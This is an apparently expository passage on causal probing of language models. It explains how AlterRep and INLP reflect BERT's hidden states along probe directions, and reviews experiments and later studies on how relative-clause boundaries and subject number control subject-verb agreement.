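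Later layers may shrink the nullspace component, even though the edit leaves it unchanged. BERT's layers include normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors they receive. At α = 4, the edit increases the length of (3, −1, 2) from about 3.7 to 12.8. If a later step shrank the edited vector back to its original length, the third coordinate would fall from 2 to about 0.6. A large α can therefore weaken other information relative to the concept.

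### Boundaries that miss the origin

The proof assumes each probe predicts from the sign of w·h, so the boundary is where w·h = 0. Many linear classifiers, including standard SVMs, add a constant bias term b and predict from the sign of w·h + b, which moves the boundary to where w·h = −b.

Deletion makes a probe useless even if the probe has a bias term b, because the probe then outputs b for every hidden state. The bias matters for reflection, because the researcher has to know where the boundary lies to be sure of crossing it.

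Suppose a probe has a bias term of −5, so its boundary is at 5 and it predicts "inside" for larger coordinates. A hidden state with a coordinate of 3 is on the "outside" side. When AlterRep's rule is used to create the positive version, it keeps the sign because 3 is already positive. At α = 1 the coordinate stays at 3 and the probe still predicts "outside". At α = 4 the coordinate becomes 12 and the probe predicts "inside".

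A large magnitude does not always move a representation across the boundary. A coordinate of 1 would become only 4 at α = 4, still short of the boundary. Full reflection does worse in this example, moving 3 to −3 at α = 1 and to −12 at α = 4, further from the boundary each time.

The negative version always lands on its side of the boundary, because its coordinate can never be above zero, but it can move much too far. AlterRep's rule sends a coordinate of 7, which is 2 units above the boundary, to −7, which is 12 units below it. A bias term can therefore make one version fail to reach its side and the other overshoot, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in how the network uses the two values.

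Reflecting about the true boundary avoids both errors. For a direction of length one, the formula is:

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w

A coordinate of 3 becomes 3 − 2(3 − 5) = 7, which is its exact mirror image because both are 2 units from the boundary at 5. The informal GPT-2 trial described earlier did something similar, using the median coordinate as the boundary.

The same correction works for targeted reflection at any magnitude. If the boundary along a direction is at t, the coordinate c becomes t + α|c − t| in the positive version and t − α|c − t| in the negative one. If the directions are perpendicular, the researcher can correct each coordinate separately, and the proof holds again with distances measured from each probe's boundary.

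Another solution is to train the probe without a bias term, which forces its boundary through the origin. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) does this in a method for editing the hidden states of text-generating models. It multiplies the hidden state by the following matrix, where θ is the probe's weight vector:

H = I − 2θθᵀ / (θᵀθ)

Dividing by θᵀθ means the weight vector does not need to have unit length. The result is the same as full reflection with one direction and α = 1.

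Leaving out the bias term can make the probe depend on features unrelated to the concept. Suppose "outside" hidden states are at (3, 5) and "inside" ones at (7, 5). Only the first coordinate differs, and a probe with a bias term could place its boundary at 5 on that axis. An SVM without a bias term has to use the second coordinate in place of the bias, and its weights point along (1, −1). Reflection then sends (3, 5) to (5, 3), which is on the "inside" side but not at (7, 5). The second coordinate has changed even though it carried no information about the concept.

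Centring the data before training the probe prevents this. The midpoint between the two groups is (5, 5), and subtracting it moves them to (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A probe without a bias term can then separate them using only the first coordinate. Reflection sends (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and adding the midpoint back gives (7, 5).

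## Experiments on relative-clause boundaries in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues applied AlterRep to the boundary of the relative clause, which BERT needs when an attractor stands between the subject and its verb. Reversing the boundary in the middle layers of BERT-base raised the probability of the wrong verb, as expected from the grammar, but by at most 14 percentage points. The edit had no clear effect in the other layers, although probes could detect the boundary there too.

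### Training sentences

The probes were trained on sentences built from templates that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen published in 2019. Five sets of sentences each contain a different type of relative clause. Two more sets use nearly the same words in nearly the same order but join two verb phrases with *and* (coordination). Each set has 4,800 sentences. The table shows the start of an example from each set, with the relative clause or the corresponding words in bold.

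| Structure | Beginning of an example |
|---|---|
| Object clause | The conspiracy **that the employee welcomed** … |
| Reduced object clause | The conspiracy **the employee welcomed** … |
| Passive clause | The conspiracy **that was welcomed by the employee** … |
| Reduced passive clause | The conspiracy **welcomed by the employee** … |
| Subject clause | The employee **that welcomed the conspiracy** … |
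| Coordination, matched to object and passive clauses | The conspiracy **welcomed the employee** and … |
| Coordination, matched to subject clauses | The employee **welcomed the conspiracy** and … |

In an object clause, the noun before the clause is the object of the clause's verb, so the employee welcomes the conspiracy. In a subject clause, that noun is the verb's subject. Reduced clauses leave out *that*, and reduced passives also leave out *was*.

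All the verbs are in the past tense, because most English past-tense verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural. With present-tense verbs, the probes could have picked up grammatical number along with the clause boundary. Reflection might then have changed the number of the missing verb directly, and the researchers could have mistaken this for an effect of the boundary. Unreduced passive clauses are a partial exception, since *was* marks number.

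No training sentence has one relative clause inside another. With nested clauses, a word could be inside one clause, two, or more, so the labels "inside" and "outside" would not be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a variant of the method could handle this by using the depth of nesting, up to a fixed limit, as the concept.

### Choosing words outside the clause

Training each probe also requires hidden states from outside a relative clause, and the choice of these negative examples affects what the probe learns. One option would be to take them only from the rest of the same sentence. In *My cousin that liked the book hated movies*, the words *that liked the book* would be inside the clause, and *my cousin* and *hated movies* would be outside. If certain words appeared mostly inside clauses, a probe could then do well by recognising those words.

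If the negative examples came only from coordination sentences, every word taken from a relative-clause sentence would be labeled "inside". A probe could then succeed by detecting whether the sentence contained a relative clause, without identifying where the clause began or ended.

Ravfogel and colleagues used both sources. *Book* is inside a relative clause in the sentence above but outside one in *My cousin liked the book and hated movies*, so the word alone does not determine the label. The type of sentence does not determine it either, because *cousin* and *book* have different labels within the relative-clause sentence.

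This design can't exclude every shortcut. For example, in sentences with an unreduced clause, a probe might respond to how recently the word *that* appeared. This cue would be useless for reduced clauses, so testing directions from one clause type on another partly guards against it.

### Test sentences and measurements

The test sentences came from a separate collection that Marvin and Linzen published in 2018. It includes sentences with subject clauses and both kinds of object clause, such as *The skater that the officers love is happy*. Ravfogel and colleagues added passive clauses with matching vocabulary and used 1,750 sentences for each construction. They kept only sentences whose main verb was *is* or *are*, because both forms are very common.

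They masked the main verb and edited its hidden state in one layer at a time, using targeted reflection with m = 8 and α = 4. They had collected the directions separately for each type of relative clause. For these verbs, the positive or "inside" version of the hidden state is wrong, and the negative or "outside" version is right.

The main measure was the error probability, which is the probability of the wrong verb divided by the summed probability of the wrong and right verbs. If BERT gives *is* a probability of 0.60 and *are* 0.15 in the skater sentence, the error probability is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. Accuracy would count this sentence as correct because *is* has the higher probability. The error probability is more sensitive because it can change even when an edit leaves BERT's preferred verb the same.

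### What grammar predicts

If BERT follows English grammar and the edit succeeds in changing the clause boundary, the results should match three predictions:

- **Attractors:** In sentences with an attractor, the "inside" edit should increase the error probability and the "outside" edit should reduce it.
- **Other sentences:** Neither edit should have an effect when there is no attractor, as in *The officers that love the skaters MASK nice*, or when there is no relative clause, as in *The officer MASK nice*.
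- **Other clause types:** If BERT represents all relative clauses in the same way, directions learned from one type should have the same effect on sentences with another type.

The attractor prediction is clearest for object clauses such as the one in the skater sentence, where the verb inside the clause agrees with the attractor. It is less clear for subject and passive clauses, where the verb inside agrees with the noun outside. In *the officers that love the skater*, *love* agrees with *officers*, and in *the skater that was admired by the officers*, *was* agrees with *skater*. A strict application of the grammar would therefore give a verb of the same number on either side of the boundary. If the "inside" edit increased errors in such sentences, BERT would seem to be following a looser rule, such as making the verb agree with whichever noun is inside the clause. The main results are averages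 over all five types, so they do not separate the strict rule from the looser one.

### Results in BERT-base

Before any edit, BERT-base gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 95% of the sentences with attractors, and its average error probability was 8%. The "inside" edit increased the error probability when Ravfogel and colleagues applied it in the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12). The largest increase was 14 percentage points, to about 22%, in layer 7.

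The "outside" edit lowered the error probability by at most 2 points in layers 5 and 6, and the margins of error before and after the edit overlapped. Even a perfect edit could not have lowered it by more than 8 points. In most sentences, the hidden state already encoded that the verb was outside the clause, so the edit had little to correct.

To get around this limit, the researchers looked separately at the sentences that BERT had initially got wrong. In these, the "outside" edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points, again in layer 6. At best, it switched BERT's preference from the wrong verb to the right one in 30% of them. BERT had initially got only about 5% of the sentences with attractors wrong, so the switches would raise accuracy on sentences with attractors by about 1.5 points.

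The 30% figure may overstate the role of the clause boundary. BERT had chosen the wrong verb in all of these sentences, so any switch counts as an improvement, even one that a random edit would also cause. The published results for random edits cover the full set of sentences, not this subset, so it is hard to tell how many switches would have happened anyway. The remaining 70% could have several explanations. For example, BERT may have misrepresented whether the subject was singular or plural, in which case correcting the boundary would not help.

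Even after the increase to 22%, the right verb still had most of the probability on average. If the edit had completely reversed the boundary, and BERT had used no other information to find the subject, the wrong verb should have become the usual choice. Part of the boundary information may lie outside the eight directions. The hidden states of the other tokens also still encode the original sentence structure, which later layers can use through attention. Hao and Linzen later obtained much larger effects by reflecting grammatical number itself.

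### Why the effect appears only in the middle layers

In all 12 layers, not counting the starting word vectors, which contain no information from other words, linear probes could tell words inside a relative clause from words outside it with more than 90% accuracy for all five clause types. Yet the edit had the predicted effect in only four layers. Ravfogel and colleagues cite this as further evidence that a probe can detect information that does not affect the model's behaviour. Amnesic probing had given a similar result, since deleting phrase boundaries from masked words did the most harm in the middle layers.

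The experiment shows only the layers where editing this one token can change the verb, so boundary information in the early and late layers may still contribute to the prediction. An edit in an early layer leaves the neighbouring tokens unchanged, and later layers could use them to restore the original boundary at the gap. By the late layers, BERT may already have selected the noun that determines the verb and stored the verb's number separately, in which case changing the boundary would no longer affect the verb.

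### Could general damage explain the errors?

Damage to the hidden state could also produce more errors in sentences with attractors. If an edit made it harder for BERT to identify the subject, BERT might rely more on nearby nouns. In *The skater that the officers love MASK happy*, the nearby noun *officers* favours the wrong verb. The singular *officer* would favour the right verb, so the same damage might cause no errors. The researchers found no significant change in sentences without attractors, as predicted, but damage to the representation of the subject would also give that result.

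Comparing the two versions of the edit is more informative, because they alter the same eight coordinates but only the "inside" version increased the error probability. On sentences that BERT had got wrong, the "outside" version reduced that probability. Damage to the representation alone would not normally cause the two versions to have opposite effects.

But the comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the edit that caused the errors also moved most hidden states further from their original positions. For example, if a coordinate is −1, which correctly means "outside", then at α = 4 the "outside" edit moves it 3 units, to −4, while the "inside" edit moves it 5 units, to 4.

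Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ten random subspaces, drawing the directions from a normal distribution and applying the same reflection. Some of these edits changed the error probability very slightly, but the changes did not match any of the predictions. Reversing eight arbitrary directions is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

A random edit may also be smaller than one based on INLP. Eight random dimensions out of 768 contain on average about 1% of a hidden state's squared length, while directions that separate two groups may contain more. Reflection multiplies the hidden state's component in the subspace, so two edits with the same m and α can move a hidden state by different distances. A stricter control would use random directions but move each hidden state as far as the INLP edit does.

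The edits had no significant effect on simple sentences without relative clauses, such as *The officer MASK nice*. If the eight directions had encoded the verb's number, the edits should have caused errors in these sentences too.

The researchers also tested sentences such as *The bankers knew the officer MASK nice*. The missing verb is in a subordinate clause, but not a relative clause, because the clause is the object of *knew* and does not modify a noun. If BERT encoded the boundaries of all subordinate clauses the same way, the "outside" edit should have made the verb more likely to agree with *bankers*. The edit had no significant effect, which suggests that the directions are specific to relative clauses. This is weaker evidence than a positive effect would be, because BERT might encode the other kind of clause in a related form that the edit did not affect.

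### Transfer between types of relative clause

To test whether BERT has a general category of relative clause, Ravfogel and colleagues used directions learned from one type of relative clause to edit sentences containing another. The error probabilities changed in the same pattern as before, but by less. They conclude that BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared between types and partly specific to each.

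The evidence for a shared part is fairly strong. The directions came from past-tense sentences about conspiracies and employees but changed the choice between *is* and *are* in present-tense sentences about skaters and officers. The edit also worked across different clause types, so it can't depend entirely on features specific to one type. The result fits the 2019 study that supplied the templates and found signs that language models group relative clauses hierarchically.

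The published comparison averages over all pairs of different clause types, so it remains uncertain how general the category is. Directions should transfer well between full and reduced object clauses, which differ only in the word *that*. Transfer from a subject clause to a reduced passive would be much better evidence of an abstract category, but the average does not show how well each pair worked.

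Shared training data may also have made some of the directions more alike. The probes for object and passive relative clauses, both full and reduced, drew negative examples (words outside a relative clause) from the same set of coordination sentences. This could increase the apparent overlap between these four types, but it would not by itself explain why the directions affect agreement.

The evidence for a separate, type-specific part is weaker. Reflection may lose strength across clause types because BERT encodes part of the boundary differently in each type, as the researchers propose. INLP could also cause the loss, because a probe's direction depends partly on unrelated variation in its training data. Probes trained on two clause types could find different directions even if BERT encoded the boundary identically in both. Reflection would then work best on the type used for training.

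### Smaller and larger versions of BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT-large and four smaller models that Turc and colleagues released in 2019. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's dimensions that an eight-dimensional subspace takes up.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Layers with the predicted effect | Share taken up by eight directions |
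|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none | 6.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 | 3.1% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 | 1.6% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4 and 5 | 1.6% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5 to 8 | 1.0% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12 to 17 | 0.8% |

In BERT-large, as in BERT-base, the effect was limited to the middle layers and did not appear with random subspaces. In the smaller models, random subspaces changed the error probability more than in BERT-base. One likely reason is that eight directions make up a larger share of a shorter vector, so even a random edit changes more of it. The researchers therefore counted a layer only if its effect exceeded that of the random edits. In those layers, the "inside" edit increased the error probability and the "outside" edit did not.

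The results for the two smallest models provide little evidence about clause boundaries. Their error probabilities stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between *is* and *are*. BERT-tiny may lack a usable representation of the boundary, or it may fail at agreement across a relative clause for some other reason. Either way, there was almost no correct behaviour for the edit to disrupt.

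### Later work on related constructions

Relative clauses are one type of filler-gap construction, in which a word or phrase appears away from the position where the listener interprets it. In *the boy who the man liked*, the missing object of *liked* is the gap, and *who*, which refers to the boy, is the filler. Questions such as *Who did the man like?* also have a filler and a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models process seven such constructions similarly. They used models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which predict the next word from left to right.

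Their edit, distributed alignment search (DAS), replaces part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of another. The researchers ran Pythia on pairs of sentences such as *The boy who the man liked*, where the next word could be *was*, and *The boy and the man liked*, where it could be *him*. They then copied the hidden state's coordinate along a single direction from one sentence to the other. If the coordinate is −2 in the sentence they edit and 5 in its partner, DAS changes the −2 to 5. Reflection doesn't use the partner sentence, and would change the −2 to 2 with α = 1 or to 8 with α = 4.

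INLP finds its directions without using the model's output, whereas DAS trains its direction so that copying the coordinate produces the desired next word. DAS is therefore more likely to find a direction that affects the output, but an effect on sentences like those in its training set is weaker evidence, because DAS was trained to produce it. The more important test is whether the direction works on constructions it was not trained on.

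Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. At every word position in single-clause sentences, these directions had significantly larger effects on the held-out construction than on either of two control tasks. One control task used the same kinds of final words as the filler-gap sentences but had no gap, so a preference for particular words could not explain the transfer. The effect was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences both referred to people or both to things, although this distinction does not change the construction's grammar.

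Directions from other constructions had noticeably less effect on relative clauses than on most of the others, and directions from relative clauses did not transfer widely. The researchers had expected frequent constructions to transfer well, and relative clauses were the most frequent in their sample of web text, with 504 examples in 16,622 sentences. They attribute the weak transfer to grammatical differences, since the relative clause was the only construction they studied that attaches to a noun.

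These findings are compatible with the AlterRep results and, like them, show partial sharing. But they do not confirm that BERT has a common category for different kinds of relative clause. All the relative clauses in the 2025 experiments have a missing object, so the experiments could not test transfer to subject or passive clauses. They also studied the presence of a gap rather than the boundary of the clause.

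Their agreement control also can't answer AlterRep's question of whether changing the clause structure would alter agreement. The control compares *The boy that the man liked* with *The boys that the man liked*, which should be followed by *is* and *are* respectively. Both contain a relative clause, so copying information about the gap from one to the other should have little effect on the verb. The control shows only that a direction for gaps does not carry number.

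Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found a similar limit on sharing in a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what a child encounters. They used DAS on questions and on topicalization, in which an object moves to the front, as in *The author, the teacher liked*. Their score is the logarithm of how far an edit shifts the odds from the original next word to the intended one, so a score of 3 means a shift by a factor of about 20. At the end of training, directions scored 10.6 and 9.8 on the constructions they came from. The scores were 7.8 from topicalization to questions and 6.2 from questions to topicalization. Transfer was substantial, but each direction still worked best on its own construction.

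This sharing may also extend across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to four models and fifteen languages. Directions that controlled subject-verb agreement in one language also affected agreement in others, more strongly when the languages had similar grammar. They found the same for pronoun gender and for embedded questions with a missing object. They did not compare types of relative clause, so their results are better evidence for shared grammatical representations in general than for the specific category that AlterRep tested.

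*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) provides a closer link between relative clauses and agreement. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching, which requires no training, to replace the values of whole components in Pythia with those from a paired sentence. In the 1-billion-parameter model, three attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism), all in the middle layers, stood out in all seven filler-gap constructions studied, including relative clauses.

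They then multiplied the output of these heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model's judgements of subject-verb agreement improved, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track sentence structure more generally. This fits the idea that a language model uses information about clauses to find the right subject, although the experiment amplified entire heads and did not isolate the clause boundary.

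The same paper reports that DAS directions often failed on sentences with new vocabulary and a different template, whereas activation patching gave consistent results. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that methods with a training step need tests on unfamiliar sentences. AlterRep also has a training step and has passed part of such a test, because its test sentences came from a different collection and tense than its training sentences. But both collections consist of template-generated sentences, so success on them does not establish that the same directions control agreement in ordinary text.

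## Experiments on subject number in BERT

BERT-base still gave most of the probability to the correct verb after the clause boundary was reversed. In 2023, Hao and Linzen got a much larger effect by reversing the subject's number instead. When they edited every hidden state in layer 8, BERT chose the wrong verb form in 84.6% of sentences, compared with 8.3% before the edit.

### Editing the subject or every token

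Hao and Linzen took their sentences, such as *The author that the teacher admires is happy*, from the relative-clause study. They collected BERT-base's hidden states at the main subject (*author* in this example), labelled them singular or plural, and ran INLP on a balanced sample of 4,000. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh samples.

They then masked the main verb in the test sentences and applied full reflection to one layer at a time. Their main results use m = 8 and α = 4, which had the largest effect of the settings they tried. Local edits changed only the subject's hidden state, while global edits used the directions learned from subjects to change the hidden states of all tokens, including the masked verb. AlterRep had edited only the masked verb.

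BERT's prediction counts as singular if *is* has a higher probability than *are*, and as plural otherwise. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which this prediction matches the subject's number.

### Accuracy near zero and accuracy near 50%

At layer 8, the global edit lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, and the local edit lowered it to 57.5%.

Reversing every one of BERT's choices would have reduced its accuracy to 8.3%. The global edit brought accuracy within about 7 points of that. If the edit had only erased the subject's number, accuracy would have been near 50%.

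A consistently wrong strategy could also produce an accuracy near zero. For example, if the noun nearest the verb always differed in number from the subject, a damaged network that copied that noun's number would always be wrong. But the noun inside the clause matches the subject in some test sentences and differs from it in others, so copying its number would give the right verb in one of these groups, whether or not the edit had also reversed the noun's number.

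The local result, an accuracy of 57.5%, is harder to interpret. BERT may have lost the subject's number and mostly guessed, or the edit may have reversed the verb in some sentences and changed nothing in others. For example, accuracy would be about 58% if the edit reversed every choice in 40% of the sentences and had no effect in the rest. Hao and Linzen's results for different types of sentence favour the second explanation.

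### How number moves through the layers

In *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, only the word *author* shows that the subject is singular. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* shows it too. Hao and Linzen call this verb a redundant cue, and BERT could use it to predict the right form of the main verb without using the subject.

Without a redundant cue, editing the subject alone in any layer from 0 (the starting word vectors) to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, as did editing every token. The verb's form therefore depended on the hidden state at a single position. With a redundant cue, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with the embedded verb. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the subject's number over several positions when more than one word indicates it.

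This explanation works for the middle layers but not for layer 0, where each vector encodes only a word and its position. *Author* and *admires* are the only words there that carry the subject's number, so reversing both should reverse the main verb. If the edit had no effect even in layer 0, it probably failed to reverse *admires*. The probes had learned number from nouns, and BERT may encode the number of verbs along different directions.

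Neither the local nor the global edit had any effect in layers 10 to 12. This is surprising because BERT predicts the verb from the last hidden state at the gap, so the information that selects the verb has to be there by layer 12, and the global edit did change that hidden state. Hao and Linzen suspected that the subject's position was no longer a good place to learn the directions, so they trained new probes on hidden states from the main verb's position and reflected the hidden state at the gap along the new directions. Accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%, about what a complete reversal would give.

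The first run therefore failed to find the right directions in these layers. Without the second run, its result could have been mistaken for evidence that BERT's last layers store number nonlinearly.

The relative-clause study may have the same problem. Ravfogel and colleagues learned their directions from ordinary words but applied them to a masked verb, and the late layers may encode the clause boundary differently at a masked token. Training probes on masked tokens could test whether this explains why the edit had no effect in those layers.

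Other language models also move information about number from the subject towards the position where they predict the verb. In Boguraev and colleagues' multilingual experiments, swapping coordinates worked in the early layers at early words, in the middle layers at the words in between, and in the late layers at the final position. *Mission* (2024) used a similar technique on GPT-2 models and found that they track agreement through the positions of the determiner, subject and verb.

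### Replication and side effects

Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random initial weights. The results were similar, so they are not specific to one training run.

They also tested whether the number subspace encodes anything besides number. They reflected the hidden states of number-neutral words, defined as all words except nouns and verbs, and measured BERT's perplexity on those words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Reflection across the number subspace did not raise it, while reflection across a random eight-dimensional subspace raised it by a factor of 52.8 on average. A rise that large means the typical probability of the right word fell to about a fiftieth of its earlier value.

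The first half of this result is good evidence that the edit is selective. The comparison with random subspaces is less informative because the two edits may differ in size, as in the relative-clause study. Here the random edit may be larger, since number-neutral words may have coordinates near zero along the number directions. The test also leaves out nouns and verbs, so it can't show whether the edit changes their tense or meaning along with their number.

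The damage from random subspaces also raises a question about the control in the relative-clause study, where random reflections barely changed the error probability. That measure only compares *is* with *are*, so it would stay the same if an edit made both verbs fifty times less likely. The random edits in that study changed one token per sentence and may have done less harm, but the error probability would not have shown such harm.

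### Why the effect is larger than for clause boundaries

BERT was wrong about equally often before the edit in the two studies, by their different measures, but the results afterwards were far apart:

| | Clause boundary (2021) | Subject number (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens edited | The gap | All tokens |
| Type of reflection | Targeted | Full |
| Sentences | With attractors | With and without attractors |
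| Measure | Average error probability | Share of sentences with the wrong verb preferred |
| Before the edit | 8% | 8.3% |
| After the edit | About 22% (layer 7) | 84.6% (layer 8) |

Part of the gap comes from the features themselves. Number directly determines the verb's form, whereas the clause boundary affects it only by indicating which noun is the subject. Even completely reversing the boundary would leave BERT with other evidence about the subject, such as word order.

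The effect also depends on which tokens are edited. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject token at layer 8, accuracy fell by 34 points instead of 76. AlterRep also edited only one token, which may have limited its effect.

Similar changes in error probability can also have very different effects on accuracy. Suppose an edit raises the probability share of the wrong verb from 45% to 55% in every sentence. The average error probability rises by 10 points, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero. If the share instead rises from 8% to 22% in every sentence, accuracy does not change.

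Hao and Linzen write that the largest effect in the earlier study was "no more than 35 percentage points", without explaining the figure's source. It cannot refer to the main result, which was 14 points. It most likely refers to the sentences where BERT initially chose the wrong verb. The "outside" edit switched BERT to the right verb in up to 30% of these, and 35 may be a cautious upper bound read from the graph of that result. If so, the figure makes the earlier study's effect look larger than it was overall, since it describes only a small group of sentences.

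Hao and Linzen infer from the weaker earlier results that a linear encoding is "only a relatively small part" of how a model represents such features. The comparison does not support this for clause boundaries, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. A fair test would reflect both features at the same positions, with the same rule and measure.

### Does the encoding determine the verb?

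Hao and Linzen's main claim is that the linear encoding of number *determines* BERT's choice of verb. Earlier experiments had shown only that linear encodings influence it. The near-complete reversal at layer 8 is strong evidence that the encoding can control the choice. But it does not show that BERT normally relies only on this encoding, because the edit also made the encoding four times stronger than usual.

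Suppose the number subspace contributes 1 towards a singular verb and some other encoding contributes 3. The total is 4, so the verb is singular. Reflection at α = 4 changes the first contribution to −4, which makes the total −1 and the verb plural. The linear encoding then determines the outcome, although it normally supplies only a quarter of the total. At α = 1 the total would be −1 + 3 = 2, and the verb would stay singular. Hao and Linzen found the same general pattern at α = 1, with weaker effects, so this example probably exaggerates how much a large α matters. They don't report deleting the number subspace, which would be another useful test because accuracy should fall to about 50% if nothing else encodes number.

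The reversal at layer 12 is less surprising than the one at layer 8. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) points out that many language models compute each word's score as a linear function of the last hidden state. The difference between the scores of *are* and *is* then depends on a single direction, so a linear edit can always reverse the choice. This is only roughly true of BERT, which has a small nonlinear step before its final scores. States edited at layer 8 still pass through four more layers, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the edit will reverse the verb.

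Hao and Linzen also describe the mechanism of verb conjugation as linear and "far from being a black box". Their experiment supports this description of how BERT stores number, but conjugation also requires identifying which noun is the subject. The global edit reverses number everywhere and leaves that step unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about how BERT identifies the subject.

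Another limitation is that the sentences all follow uniform templates. Hao and Linzen acknowledge this, and note that in natural text the choice of verb may also depend on the surrounding discourse or on which words commonly occur together. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, counts their study among those that "go a long way" towards showing that language models represent syntax, but still calls evidence of this kind preliminary.

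### Number and other features in newer models

Schiffman (2026) ran the closest later experiment in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reflecting subject number in six models that generate text from left to right. The method looks for directions along which the hidden states vary a lot and that affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. In each model, a single direction in a late layer was enough. Unlike INLP, this method uses the model's output to find the direction. But the direction it found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the difference between the average singular and plural hidden states, which requires only the labels.

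Schiffman tested the direction on prompts such as *The key to the cabinets*, editing only the last token. The scores below give the probability that the model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is complete reversal.

| Model | Parameters | No edit | Direction deleted | Direction reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
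| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Reflection reversed the preference almost completely in all six models. In *The key next to the cabinets*, it lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75.

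Deletion should have brought the scores to about 0.5, but they fell well below that, likely because every prompt contained an attractor. With the subject's number deleted, the remaining information may have favoured the attractor's number, which was always wrong. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence of reversal here than in Hao and Linzen's experiment, although reflection did lower the scores further than deletion in every model. Schiffman also ran controls on prompts in which the two nouns' numbers varied independently, and found that the direction was still necessary for agreement.

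In a further test, the models generated longer passages while Schiffman reflected the last hidden state whenever *is*, *are*, *was* or *were* was a likely next word. Schiffman measured each coordinate from the average hidden state instead of from zero, and made the reflection just strong enough to reverse the preference between singular and plural verbs. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Errors with those four verbs are expected, because the procedure adjusted the edit until they appeared. Errors with *has* and *have*, which were not used to find the direction, are better evidence that it encodes number in general.

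Reflection works best if singular and plural lie on opposite sides of a boundary. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) suggest that the models they tested instead mark plurals and treat singular as the default. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In Pythia-70M, removing "plural" features from a plural subject led the model to produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject led it to produce plural verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

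If plural subjects had a coordinate of 4 and singular ones a coordinate of 0, reflection through the origin would move the plurals to −4 and leave the singulars where they were. Reflection about the midpoint, 2, would exchange the two groups. Hao and Linzen reflected through the origin and still reversed most choices, which could not have happened if singular subjects had stayed in place. BERT's number directions therefore seem to put singular and plural subjects on opposite sides of zero, but this may not be true of other models.

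Similar edits work for other grammatical features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used single autoencoder features to change number, gender and tense while a model translated between English, French and German. Each edit changes the strength of one feature rather than reflecting the hidden state across a subspace.

Khorasani and colleagues applied AlterRep to the last layer of two newer models. They evaluated the edits with separately trained probes, using measures from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). One measure, completeness, is the average probability that these probes assign to the intended value after the edit. For subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, completeness was 0.95 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.50 in Pythia-70M. For reflexive pronouns such as *themselves* after a relative clause,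 it was 0.99 in Llama and 0.50 in Pythia. On some tasks in Pythia-70M, the probes that supplied AlterRep's directions were only about 70% accurate, and Khorasani and colleagues report that this made the edits unstable. The low scores may therefore reflect poor directions more than a difference in how the smaller model uses number.

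## How far to reflect: magnitude and number of directions

Reflecting a hidden state requires choosing a magnitude, α, and a number of directions, m. The main experiments on BERT used α = 4 and m = 8. Other values gave similar patterns, but a very large α also caused errors in sentences that the edit should not have affected. One likely reason is that a large reflection lengthens the hidden state, so the network weakens the other information in it when rescaling the vector.

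### Converting between conventions

Hao and Linzen's α is always 1 higher than AlterRep's for the same edit. The table shows how edits change a coordinate of 3, which is on the unwanted side. The last column shows how far AlterRep's targeted rule moves a coordinate of −3, which is already on the wanted side.

| AlterRep's α | Hao and Linzen's α | New value of the 3 | Distance the 3 moves | Distance the −3 moves |
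|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 (mirror image) | 2 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | −12 | 15 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | −24 | 27 | 21 |

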